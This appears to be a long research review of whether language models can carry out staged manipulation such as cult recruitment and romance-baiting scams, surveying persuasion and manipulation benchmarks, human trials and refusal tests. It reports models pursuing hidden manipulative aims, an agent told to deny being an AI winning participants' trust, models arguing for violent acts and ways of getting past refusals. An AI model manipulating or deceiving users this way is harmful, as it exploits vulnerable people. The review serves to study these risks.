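An instruction to increase dependence would predictably do so. The fall under the benign instructions is more informative because it suggests that a company can make some models much less manipulative just by rewriting their instructions. But the ordinary scenarios already included a hidden objective, so the experiment does not show how DeepSeek behaves without one.

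### Radicalising a simulated person

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran longer conversations of 30 turns each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played both the influencer and the target. The researchers built 3,309 targets from real people's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey, a US survey that covers subjects such as age, religion, politics and trust in other people.

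The influencer first found out which belief mattered to the target, and the target picked another that did not. The influencer then tried to make one of these beliefs more extreme or, in control conversations, discussed it neutrally. Every five turns, the target answered questions about how important it found the belief, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it accepted violent protest or would go to war.

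All six measures rose relative to the controls, even when the influencer worked on beliefs the target had called unimportant, but the effect was stronger for beliefs the target already cared about. The increase for violent protest was small and took about ten turns to appear. In most cases the answers shifted quickly at first and then levelled off or fell back.

The advantage of building on existing beliefs fits the historical evidence that many converts were already religious seekers, but the simulation adds little to that evidence. The beliefs were mostly harmless, for example that retirement improves the quality of life or that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A simulated person who becomes more willing to go to war over a belief like these is probably following the tone of the conversation rather than being radicalised as a human would be.

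Seckin and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by checking two other beliefs. A related belief shifted along with the one under discussion, while an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable, so the target was not just giving higher answers to everything. But a model that was good at playing a consistent character would produce the same pattern.

The experiment also compared seven tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims, with a version in which the influencer chose its own approach. All of them outperformed the neutral conversation, but none was best on every measure. For example, criticising opponents produced the greatest commitment of time and acceptance of violence, but less hostility between the two sides than some other tactics.

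If different tactics affect different outcomes, a combination might achieve more than any single tactic. The experiment could not test this, because the influencer used one assigned tactic throughout the conversation.

### Red teaming with faith leaders

Human testers can find problems that a benchmark's designers did not think to include. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research in which 11 Jewish, Muslim and Christian leaders from the Seattle area tested GPT-5. The leaders tried 126 scenarios with 738 prompts, drawing partly on problems in their own congregations.

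The leaders found the results "better than expected", and the model refused many harmful requests. But all 11 gave evidence that it affirmed users uncritically, and it often accepted prophets, rituals and scriptures that the testers had made up. Six gave evidence that it kept the conversation going when it should have referred the user to a religious leader or community. The leaders also worried that their congregants could fall into radicalising "rabbit holes".

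Both habits would be useful to a cult. A founder could get help developing an invented doctrine, and a troubled believer could spend weeks with a companion that never suggests talking to anyone else. But GPT-5's replies were not attempts to recruit anyone, so the workshop found conditions in which a person might become isolated rather than a method for isolating them.

Lutz and Weyl then wrote 671 prompts based on the workshop and sent them to GPT-4o, one message at a time. Only 22.7% of the replies directed the user to another person or service. They also ran a standard Microsoft safety tool that checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It gave 87% of the cases a score of zero, including one about running up credit card debt to prepare for the rapture and others in which the user may have had religious psychosis.

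A tool of this kind would probably also miss most of a recruitment playbook, because the early stages consist of friendship, praise and invitations, none of which contains forbidden content.

The workshop was small, and the organisers encouraged testers to stop after five turns. Only two scenarios involved writing material for a new religion, two involved users who believed they were divine or chosen, and none of the 14 categories was cult recruitment. The organisers invited clergy, religious scholars and people who run faith programmes. Former cult members and fraud investigators would know different warning signs, and could look for the stages of a method as well as individual bad answers.

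### The con artist game, and what refusals hide

OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) includes MakeMePay, a test in which the model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model into handing over money.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapts MakeMePay and eight other published tests and runs them on the same 15 models. In its version of MakeMePay, the target has $100, and the con artist gets 250 attempts of up to ten rounds each. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. The paper counts a refusal as zero dollars, so a model that refuses gets the same score as one that tries and fails.

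In another of the nine tests, the model must write a paragraph supporting a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but it corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs, which gave it a low score. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false statement, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models, though those paragraphs may have been on easier topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern in PersuSafety, where it often held back but was very effective when it did not.

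A low score on a test of playbooks would be similarly ambiguous. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones such as correcting the statement. They add that developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training. The Attempt to Persuade Eval instead measures only whether a model tries to persuade.

### Different tests, different rankings

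The nine tests mostly gave different results for which models were the most persuasive. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation among the eight tests that gave reliable scores was 0.25. Excluding refusals and empty replies raised it to 0.34.

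For the five most advanced models, the average correlation between tests was 0.00. The ranking of these models, the ones regulators care about most, depended largely on the choice of test. The five tests of ordinary persuasion correlated fairly well (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation showed almost no correlation (0.03). Because there were so few tests, the researchers treat this difference as only suggestive.

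Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They observed six models in 13,590 scenarios, most of them in five settings: bargaining, a debate, a sale, a hiring-style committee and a village sharing a common fund. A model's ranking in one setting barely predicted its ranking in another (average correlation 0.055). Models that ranked higher in the debate tended to rank lower in the sale (−0.54).

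Each of these figures is imprecise. With six models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.45, so −0.54 could be chance. The average of all ten pairs is more convincing, and it agrees with what Dementaviciute and colleagues found using more models and tests developed by others.

Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the rewards and how much a model needed manipulation to succeed. A model's behaviour depended mostly on the instructions and rewards in settings where it could mislead others about what it would do, such as bargaining. It depended mostly on how much the truth would hurt the model's case in settings where it could misrepresent facts, such as the sale. The result in a sixth setting, an email inbox, matched the researchers' preregistered prediction. But with so few settings, the difference between the two groups of settings was not statistically significant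 (p = 0.106).

A confidence trick involves both kinds of deceit, because the operators lie about the investment and about what they will do with the money. If Zaman and colleagues are right, the result of a realistic test could change with the wording of the instructions, the reward offered and the quality of the investment. Evaluators would have to vary all three before calling one model more dangerous than another.

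### Simulated targets and AI judges

Model-written conversation can look very human. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people real Reddit discussions next to model-written ones, and they mistook the model-written ones for human 39% of the time. Researchers can also imitate particular people. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit users.

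A simulated target may sound like a person but not give in when a person would. Real people have savings to lose, can ask relatives for advice and can think things over between conversations, whereas a simulated target has only the text in front of it and its instructions, which may tell it to be gullible. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that replacing the simulated target with a different model changed the rankings only moderately, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that language models respond to persuasion in broadly similar ways, but experiments on people are needed to find out whether people respond the same way.

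It is also unclear how closely the AI judges' scores match human judgment. In PersuSafety, human checkers confirmed 92.6% of the judge's verdicts, but they saw those verdicts before deciding, and people who see an answer first tend to accept it. In CogManip, 14 annotators scored 1,680 conversations themselves. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.459 with the judge's, even after an adjustment for some annotators being harsher than others, which means the two sets of scores shared about a fifth of their variance (0.459² ≈ 0.21).

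Some of the disagreement came from the humans, who used the scale very differently. The judge was also instructed to name as many strategies as possible in each turn, not to give a zero lightly, and to treat one extra sympathetic sentence as possible manipulation, which probably added to the disagreement. CogManip's totals are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how manipulative any of them is. The judge also read the model's private reasoning, which a real user would never see.

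### What none of these tests isolates

None of these tests isolates recombination. They differ in how much they tell the model and how long they let it talk:

| Test | Longest conversation | What the model is told about tactics | What counts in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuSafety | 15 turns | A list of strategies, with definitions | Each strategy separately |
| CogManip | 4 turns | Nothing, but it has a hidden objective | Each strategy, and the user's resistance |
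| Simulated radicalisation | 30 turns | Usually one assigned tactic | The target's answers to a questionnaire |
| MakeMePay, as adapted in 2026 | 10 rounds | To act as a con artist | Money given |

CogManip comes closest to testing recombination, because Yue and colleagues also looked at which pairs of strategies appeared in the same conversation. The common pairs had little connection with the user's resistance, and the pairs associated with the lowest resistance were rare. Yue and colleagues suggest that a pair's effect depends on whether it includes a powerful strategy. If so, the effect comes from that strategy rather than from the combination. They did not test whether any pair had more effect than its two strategies would have had separately, which a test of recombination needs to establish.

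Models tended to blur the issue in the early turns, use invented facts and false authority in the middle, and turn to dependency and emotional blackmail towards the end. This order resembles a staged method, since cults also tighten their control after gaining a person's trust. However, it is an average over 13,000 conversations, so it does not show that any single conversation followed the whole sequence or that a model planned it. No one tried the same tactics in a different order to see whether the order mattered.

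All four tests also score conversations in which the model does the persuading, and none has the model write a plan that a human recruiter could carry out.

Researchers could adapt PersuSafety into a first test of recombination with little new work. They could give a model only the tactics of confidence tricksters, only those of cults, or both, and set it the same harmless goal each time. If the model did no better with both sets than with the more effective one alone, combining them would have added nothing. Researchers could also run the tasks without a list to see which tactics the model comes up with on its own. But 15 short turns would favour the tactics that work fastest.

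## What happens when models use staged methods on people

Romance-baiting is a scam in which criminal syndicates use a staged method on people by text message. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, then tested a language model in the scammer's role on volunteers.

### Inside the scam compounds

Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers. Most of these were trafficking survivors whom syndicates had held in compounds in South-East Asia and forced to defraud strangers. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five scam victims. They found the insiders partly through charities and survivor networks and interviewed only people who had reached safety, so the sample excludes workers still inside the compounds.

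Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the Line, they spend weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or romantic partner. In the Sinker, a senior colleague takes over and steers the victim to a fake investment platform. The victim makes small profits at first and can often withdraw them. The fraudster then presses for larger and larger sums.

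The swindlers Maurer described also used an early profit and chose their victims carefully, but many of the people who write these messages are beginners working under threat. The syndicates give them written playbooks and scripts for keeping a conversation going, answering objections and staying in character. One Malaysian survivor said that workers only had to copy and paste, though they also had extensive training in how to manipulate their targets.

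The scripts are the best evidence so far that a written method lets beginners do part of a skilled swindler's job. But nobody compared these workers with others who had no script, so the scripts' uplift is unknown. The workers also feared violence if they missed their quotas, which may explain some of their results.

The researchers mapped a division of about 300 staff in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on the Hook and the Line. These stages consist almost entirely of text conversation, so the researchers consider them easy to automate. The figure covers only this division and doesn't measure how well a model would do the work.

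In 34 interviews from late 2024 and 2025, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Managers had also begun to circulate prompts that worked well. But nobody described a model handling the whole Line stage by itself, and insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than a model.

A syndicate that already has a tested playbook needs translators and typists more than a strategist, so a model's knowledge of old frauds would add little. A newcomer with no playbook might gain more. Unlike most chatbot companies, the syndicates can also see which conversations end in a payment and could use those results to improve their methods.

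### Seven days with two strangers

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers for the trial through a university and its contacts. Four took part in a pilot. Of the other 32, ten withdrew and 22 finished. Each volunteer expected to get to know two people over WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained university staff member, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI.

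Both partners followed seven-day agendas based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install and try a harmless phone app. Neither partner asked for money, and no participant lost money.

Participants trusted the AI more, as measured by a combined score from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). A gap this large would be rare if people trusted both partners equally. The clearest difference was in emotional trust (p = 0.004). Differences in perceived reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of online trust (p = 0.085) could more easily be due to chance.

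More participants also installed the app when the AI asked them to (46%, compared with 18% for the humans). The paper gives no raw counts, but with 22 participants these percentages correspond to ten people and four. Because the samples are so small, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method) are wide, from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the humans.

The same people answered both requests, so a paired test suits the data better than Fisher's exact test, which assumes different people answered each request and gives a p-value of about 0.10. The paired test's result depends on how many people installed both apps. Its p-value is 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and 0.18 if none of them did. The evidence that people trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more willing to do what it asked.

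The two requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with its own cover story. Some participants may simply have preferred one app to the other. The human partners had only six hours of training, while workers in the compounds have months of practice. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some praised it as a good listener. It may have won trust by being more attentive than a busy colleague, regardless of what the agenda contained.

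When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants had probably noticed real differences, even if they explained them away during the week.

The trial compares an AI with novice humans carrying out a similar method. Because both partners used a playbook, it cannot show whether the playbook helped. A third partner who was friendly for a week without a playbook and then asked the same favour might have done just as well.

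### A hidden aim, with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested more directly whether a list of methods helps. Their 233 participants each considered three imaginary problems. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional difficulty, such as criticism at work. Each problem had four answers, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the answers before and after discussing the problem with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

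The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model:

- a neutral agent, with instructions to serve the user's interests;
- a manipulative agent, with a hidden aim of steering the user towards one particular harmful answer;
- an enhanced agent, with the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology and social science.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
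|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful answer, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful answer, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted towards the best answer, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Shifted towards the best answer, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

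These percentages come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral agent in financial decisions, but the gap is large with either figure.

The hidden aim made a big difference, but adding the strategies had no detectable further effect. Harmful shifts were slightly less common with the strategies, by 1.8 percentage points in financial decisions and 0.8 points in emotional ones. In a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release about another experiment, on biased investment advice, one of the researchers similarly says that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what ultimately matter.

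Sabour's comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase in harmful choices from the strategies. Each of the six groups had about 39 people, who made three decisions each. Even if all those decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the strategies' effect would extend about 13 percentage points either way in each domain, or about nine points with the two domains combined. The study could easily have missed a five-point increase.

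In financial decisions, the enhanced agent raised people's ratings of the harmful answer it was promoting more than the simpler agent did (0.68 standard deviations above the neutral group, compared with 0.48), but in emotional decisions it raised them less (0.34 compared with 0.56). The strategies may suit some decisions better than others, or both differences may be noise.

The simpler agent's instructions also told it to work out the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with the user's personality, before it chose a strategy. It could therefore draw on any tactics it had learned in training. The result fits two explanations equally well. Either the tactics add little to a hidden aim, or GPT-4o already knew them and the list added nothing new. The first would be reassuring about historical playbooks, but the second would mean that anyone who gives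 a model a hidden aim gets the tactics without having to supply them.

Explicit tactics may also make people suspicious. In financial decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the enhanced agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, about twice the share for the simpler agent. With about 38 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would matter more over several weeks than in one conversation, because a suspicious person can stop replying.

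The strategies were single moves such as charm, diversion and guilt-tripping. None needed time to develop, and the conversations would not have allowed time for one that did.

### More manipulation, much the same result

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google DeepMind, also separated a hidden aim from explicit tactics. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations of at least five exchanges about public policy, investments or food supplements.

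In one group, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In another, it had the covert goal but no instructions to use those cues, and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured whether people strengthened or reversed their opinions, and whether they then acted on them. In the policy conversations, for example, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

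The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against others, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Several of these appear in accounts of cults and fraud. Another model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its accuracy.

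Explicit instructions raised the share of replies that contained at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the two groups did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the paper reports an advantage for explicit instructions on only two of 12 outcomes: strengthening people's opinions about investments and reversing their opinions about supplements. How often the model tried to manipulate people was therefore a poor guide to how well it influenced them.

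Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those whose conversations contained attacks on others or doubts about their surroundings were more likely to. The researchers adjusted these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and did not correct for testing many associations at once.

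The associations also may not show the cues' effects. A model might use guilt because someone is already resisting, and guilt would then appear in the least successful conversations even if it helped a little. To measure the effects, researchers would have to assign the cues at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with whole strategies when they compared prompts.

Because the control group was given information cards instead of a chatbot, comparisons with it can't separate the effect of the model's covert goal from the effect of having a conversation. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version without explicit tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing opinions. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A playbook that failed on one topic or in one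 country might therefore still work elsewhere.

Finally, Akbulut and colleagues tested the model only as the manipulator, not as an adviser to a human one.

### Spotting tactics does not predict their effect

Researchers would not need to expose people to manipulation if they could judge a conversation's effect by reading it. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the UK and the US. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness.

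The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or beneficial, and whether the model knew personal details about the user. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful aim might be to make them more dependent on the chatbot, while a beneficial aim might be to encourage independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

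Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The prompts produced nine scores, for features such as truthfulness and the use of unethical strategies. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the belief change. The correlation was 0.137, so the rating explained about 2% of the variation in belief change. The other eight correlations were all between -0.05 and 0.05. The paper attributes the persuasiveness rating to PersuSafety in its table but to a different study in its text.

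Part of the problem may be that there was little to detect. Beliefs rose by only 3.3 points on average, and for half the participants they stayed about the same or fell. People also give slightly different ratings when they answer the same question twice, and nothing in the conversation can predict that noise.

Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Four models' predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46 when the models were given the conversation, the belief and the person's first rating. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 can fall much further than they can rise. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

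These results weaken any test that infers danger from the tactics in a transcript, including PersuSafety and CogManip, because the presence or absence of cult tactics in a model's messages does not show whether the messages would work. Such tests can still show that a model will try to mislead people, which is objectionable whether or not it succeeds.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the same model with and without documented methods over several weeks. Sabour and colleagues made the comparison within a single conversation, while Gressel and colleagues ran their study for a week but gave the method to everyone. An experiment that combined the two designs could directly test whether a playbook makes a model more persuasive.

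The choir could again supply a harmless goal. Researchers would recruit people who had agreed to chat with an AI for four weeks and randomly assign each of them to one of four groups:

- The first would receive an ordinary written invitation, with reminders.
- The second would talk to a model whose only instruction was to interest them in the choir.
- The third would talk to the same model with one documented method, such as the one deep canvassers use.
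- The fourth would talk to the same model with several documented methods and an instruction to combine them into a plan.

The main outcome would be whether people came to a rehearsal, because attendance is harder to misreport than an opinion. The three models would need to have the same personality, spend the same amount of time with each person every day and make the same final request, to avoid the differences between the AI and the humans in Gressel's trial. The researchers would also record information density, since a method might succeed only because it led the model to supply more facts.

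The second group has the same problem as Sabour's simpler agent, because a model given no list of methods may still use ones it learned in training. To check, the researchers could have people read a sample of the conversations, without knowing which group each came from, and note which methods appear. If the second group's model used most of the listed methods, a small difference between the groups would be weak evidence about whether the methods work.

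Suppose that 20% of the second group would come to a rehearsal, and that the methods would raise this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 293.

In this formula, 0.25 is the average of the two rates, 0.1 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 22 people in each group, that chance would be only about one in nine.

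Dropouts would increase the number of people the choir experiment needs. In Gressel's trial, ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. If the same share left the choir experiment and the researchers counted them as not attending, the two attendance rates would fall to about 21% and 14%, and each group would need roughly 470 people. Counting only those who stayed would require fewer people but would be misleading, because a method that drove many people away could look successful among the few who remained.

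Testing recombination would take an even larger experiment, because it means comparing a combination of methods with the best single method, and that difference is probably smaller. If one method brought 25% of people to a rehearsal and the combination brought 30%, detecting the difference would take about 1,250 people in each group.

Samples of this size are affordable. Two groups of 293 people who chatted for 15 minutes a day over four weeks would spend about 4,100 hours in conversation. Sabour and colleagues paid about £8 for a session of around an hour, and at that rate the study would cost roughly £33,000. Hackenburg's and DeepMind's experiments had far more participants, though each person spent much less time.

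Paying people to chat makes a trial less realistic, however. Gressel and colleagues point out that their volunteers had to keep talking, so the trial could not show whether an AI would hold a stranger's interest in the first few messages, when many real targets stop replying. The choir experiment could instead pay people for completing the surveys and leave them free to ignore the model. The results would be more realistic, but fewer people would reach the later stages, so the researchers would need to recruit more.

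### What researchers cannot ethically test

Gressel and colleagues deceived their participants with the approval of an ethics board. They screened volunteers for severe distress, monitored the chats with automatic alerts and twice-daily human checks, and told everyone the truth at the end. No participant came to harm, according to the paper, but one wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers kept the trial to a week partly to limit such attachments, which would be more likely in a trial of four weeks or more.

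Precautions also change who takes part. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, whereas real fraudsters look for people who are lonely and eager for company. Excluding the people most at risk is right, but an experiment that does so may underestimate a method's effect on them.

The stakes also have to be low, so a method that brings people to a rehearsal might not persuade anyone to hand over their savings. Researchers could safely test the friendly parts of a playbook, such as building trust and asking for small commitments, but not isolating people or making them afraid to leave.

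Researchers could avoid most of the deception by telling participants from the start that they were talking to an AI that was trying to persuade them to join a choir. A second version could hide this purpose until the final week, and comparing the two would show how much the methods depend on concealment.

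## Whether refusal and content filters prevent misuse

If staged methods work when a model uses them, the company that runs the model has two main ways to prevent misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can add a content filter, a separate program that checks messages and flags or blocks harmful ones. Both work best when a message is openly harmful, but the early messages in a staged method rarely are.

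### What a model can refuse

A model can refuse because of the request itself, the goal the user states, or a pattern that emerges over a conversation. A question about how to lure lonely people into a cult is an explicit request. A model could also refuse to write a friendly letter to newcomers if the user added that the aim was to get the newcomers' savings. Someone who asks for a welcome letter one day and help planning a weekend away the next could be a choir secretary or a cult recruiter. Only the wider pattern of requests might show which, and often it would not be enough.

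Safety datasets often consist of short, explicit requests. *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,300 Chinese safety prompts in ten categories, including crimes such as fraud. Crowdworkers tried to provoke an early chatbot, and the researchers kept the questions that drew an unsafe answer. The prompts average about 14 characters. Such a dataset could easily include a direct question about luring people into a cult, but not a method with several stages.

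The same study found that a model can identify an unsafe answer and still give one. Ziya-LLaMA-13B picked the safe option in about 90% of multiple-choice questions, but only 78% of the answers it wrote were safe.

Stating a harmful goal may also affect refusals less than one would expect. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Turning requests for help into questions about whether the act was acceptable had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%. The models recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so they often helped with misconduct they could identify.

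Refusal rates also vary with the type of harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined 95% of harmful requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. A recruitment plan involves no violence and reads much like advice, so models may refuse to write one less often than they refuse requests about violent crime.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes tests of longer conversations. In 16 scenarios about influence operations, a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, and partial help counts as a failure. In one case, the model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but would not write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before it had established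 what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a separate test on elections, it declined nearly all harmful requests made on their own, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 90% of the longer conversations.

These simulated users eventually gave themselves away, which a careful recruiter would not need to do. Determined users can also get around refusals, for example by retraining a model or splitting a task into parts that look harmless.

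A model that refuses a task can still be very capable of it. Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run a deceptive social media campaign lasting several weeks. It scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, while the fully trained model refused. Anthropic's higher risk threshold for manipulation includes building relationships and exploiting trust. The company called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated.

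### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Models that refuse to help with a crime may still agree to persuade someone else to commit it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to test this. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

APE contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts. The harmful acts include mass murder, human trafficking and torture. Each test has four steps:

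1. An instruction tells the model to persuade a user of one statement.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief of between 0 and 20 out of 100.
3. The two talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and their majority verdict matched the judge's 84% of the time. The test measures propensity, so a clumsy attempt counts as much as a skilful one.

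Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always declined to do so for the clearly harmful ones. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining Islamic State after the simulated user had objected on moral grounds.

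GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. Its developers had probably focused more on requests for practical help than on incitement. PersuSafety found a related gap between refusing harmful tasks and avoiding manipulative tactics.

The researchers also ran ten-round conversations, in which the models tried to persuade less often as the discussion drifted to other subjects. The models were therefore not pursuing a staged plan on their own initiative, though the researchers had not asked them to pursue one.

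### Results since 2025

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that they told Google about their findings, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. But their retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published on 10 February 2026, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on the clearly harmful topics, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

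Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering. It attempted the task about 90% of the time at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one. The setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same generation, complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Because results vary this much between releases, a good score for one model is weak evidence that the next will also score well.

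FAR.AI does not appear to have retested any later models. Inspect Evals' *APE*, part of a public collection of AI tests, reports a March 2026 run, but that run covered three models from 2025 and roughly matched the original results.

Even a score of zero on the extreme topics would be little evidence about staged recruitment, because each APE statement openly gives the conclusion the model must argue for. The Unification Church's recruiters, for example, offered companionship before doctrine. A model that invited a stranger to supper with friends would be arguing for something like APE's harmless opinions, which no model refused to argue for.

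### Refusing to mislead

A model can also refuse to argue for claims that are false, and experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that this can work. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

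GPT-4o with its normal safeguards argued for the theory in 97% of conversations where it was told to, the same rate as a version without those safeguards. It raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued against the theory, it lowered belief by 12.9 points.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even when it complied, it had only 64% of its usual effect, which it achieved by selecting true facts and leaving out the context that would have made them less suggestive.

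This seems to conflict with Hackenburg's finding that telling a model to invent claims made it no more persuasive. The subject matter probably explains the difference. A persuader can find true evidence on both sides of most policy questions, but 91% of these conspiracy theories were classified as false in fact-checking.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models and allowed them all to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It refused outright in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so belief fell by 14 points on average.

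The table gives the share of conversations in which each model tried to persuade. The two columns are only roughly comparable because some of the conspiracy results come from conversations with real people and others from simulated users.

| Model | Clearly harmful acts | Conspiracy theories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 97% | Kowal and colleagues; Costello and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 100% | Inspect Evals |
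| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 79% | Inspect Evals |
| o4-mini | 0% | 13% | Inspect Evals |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 90% or 25%, depending on reasoning | 88% | Kowal and colleagues; Costello and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 94% | Costello and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 97% | Costello and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 21% | Costello and colleagues |

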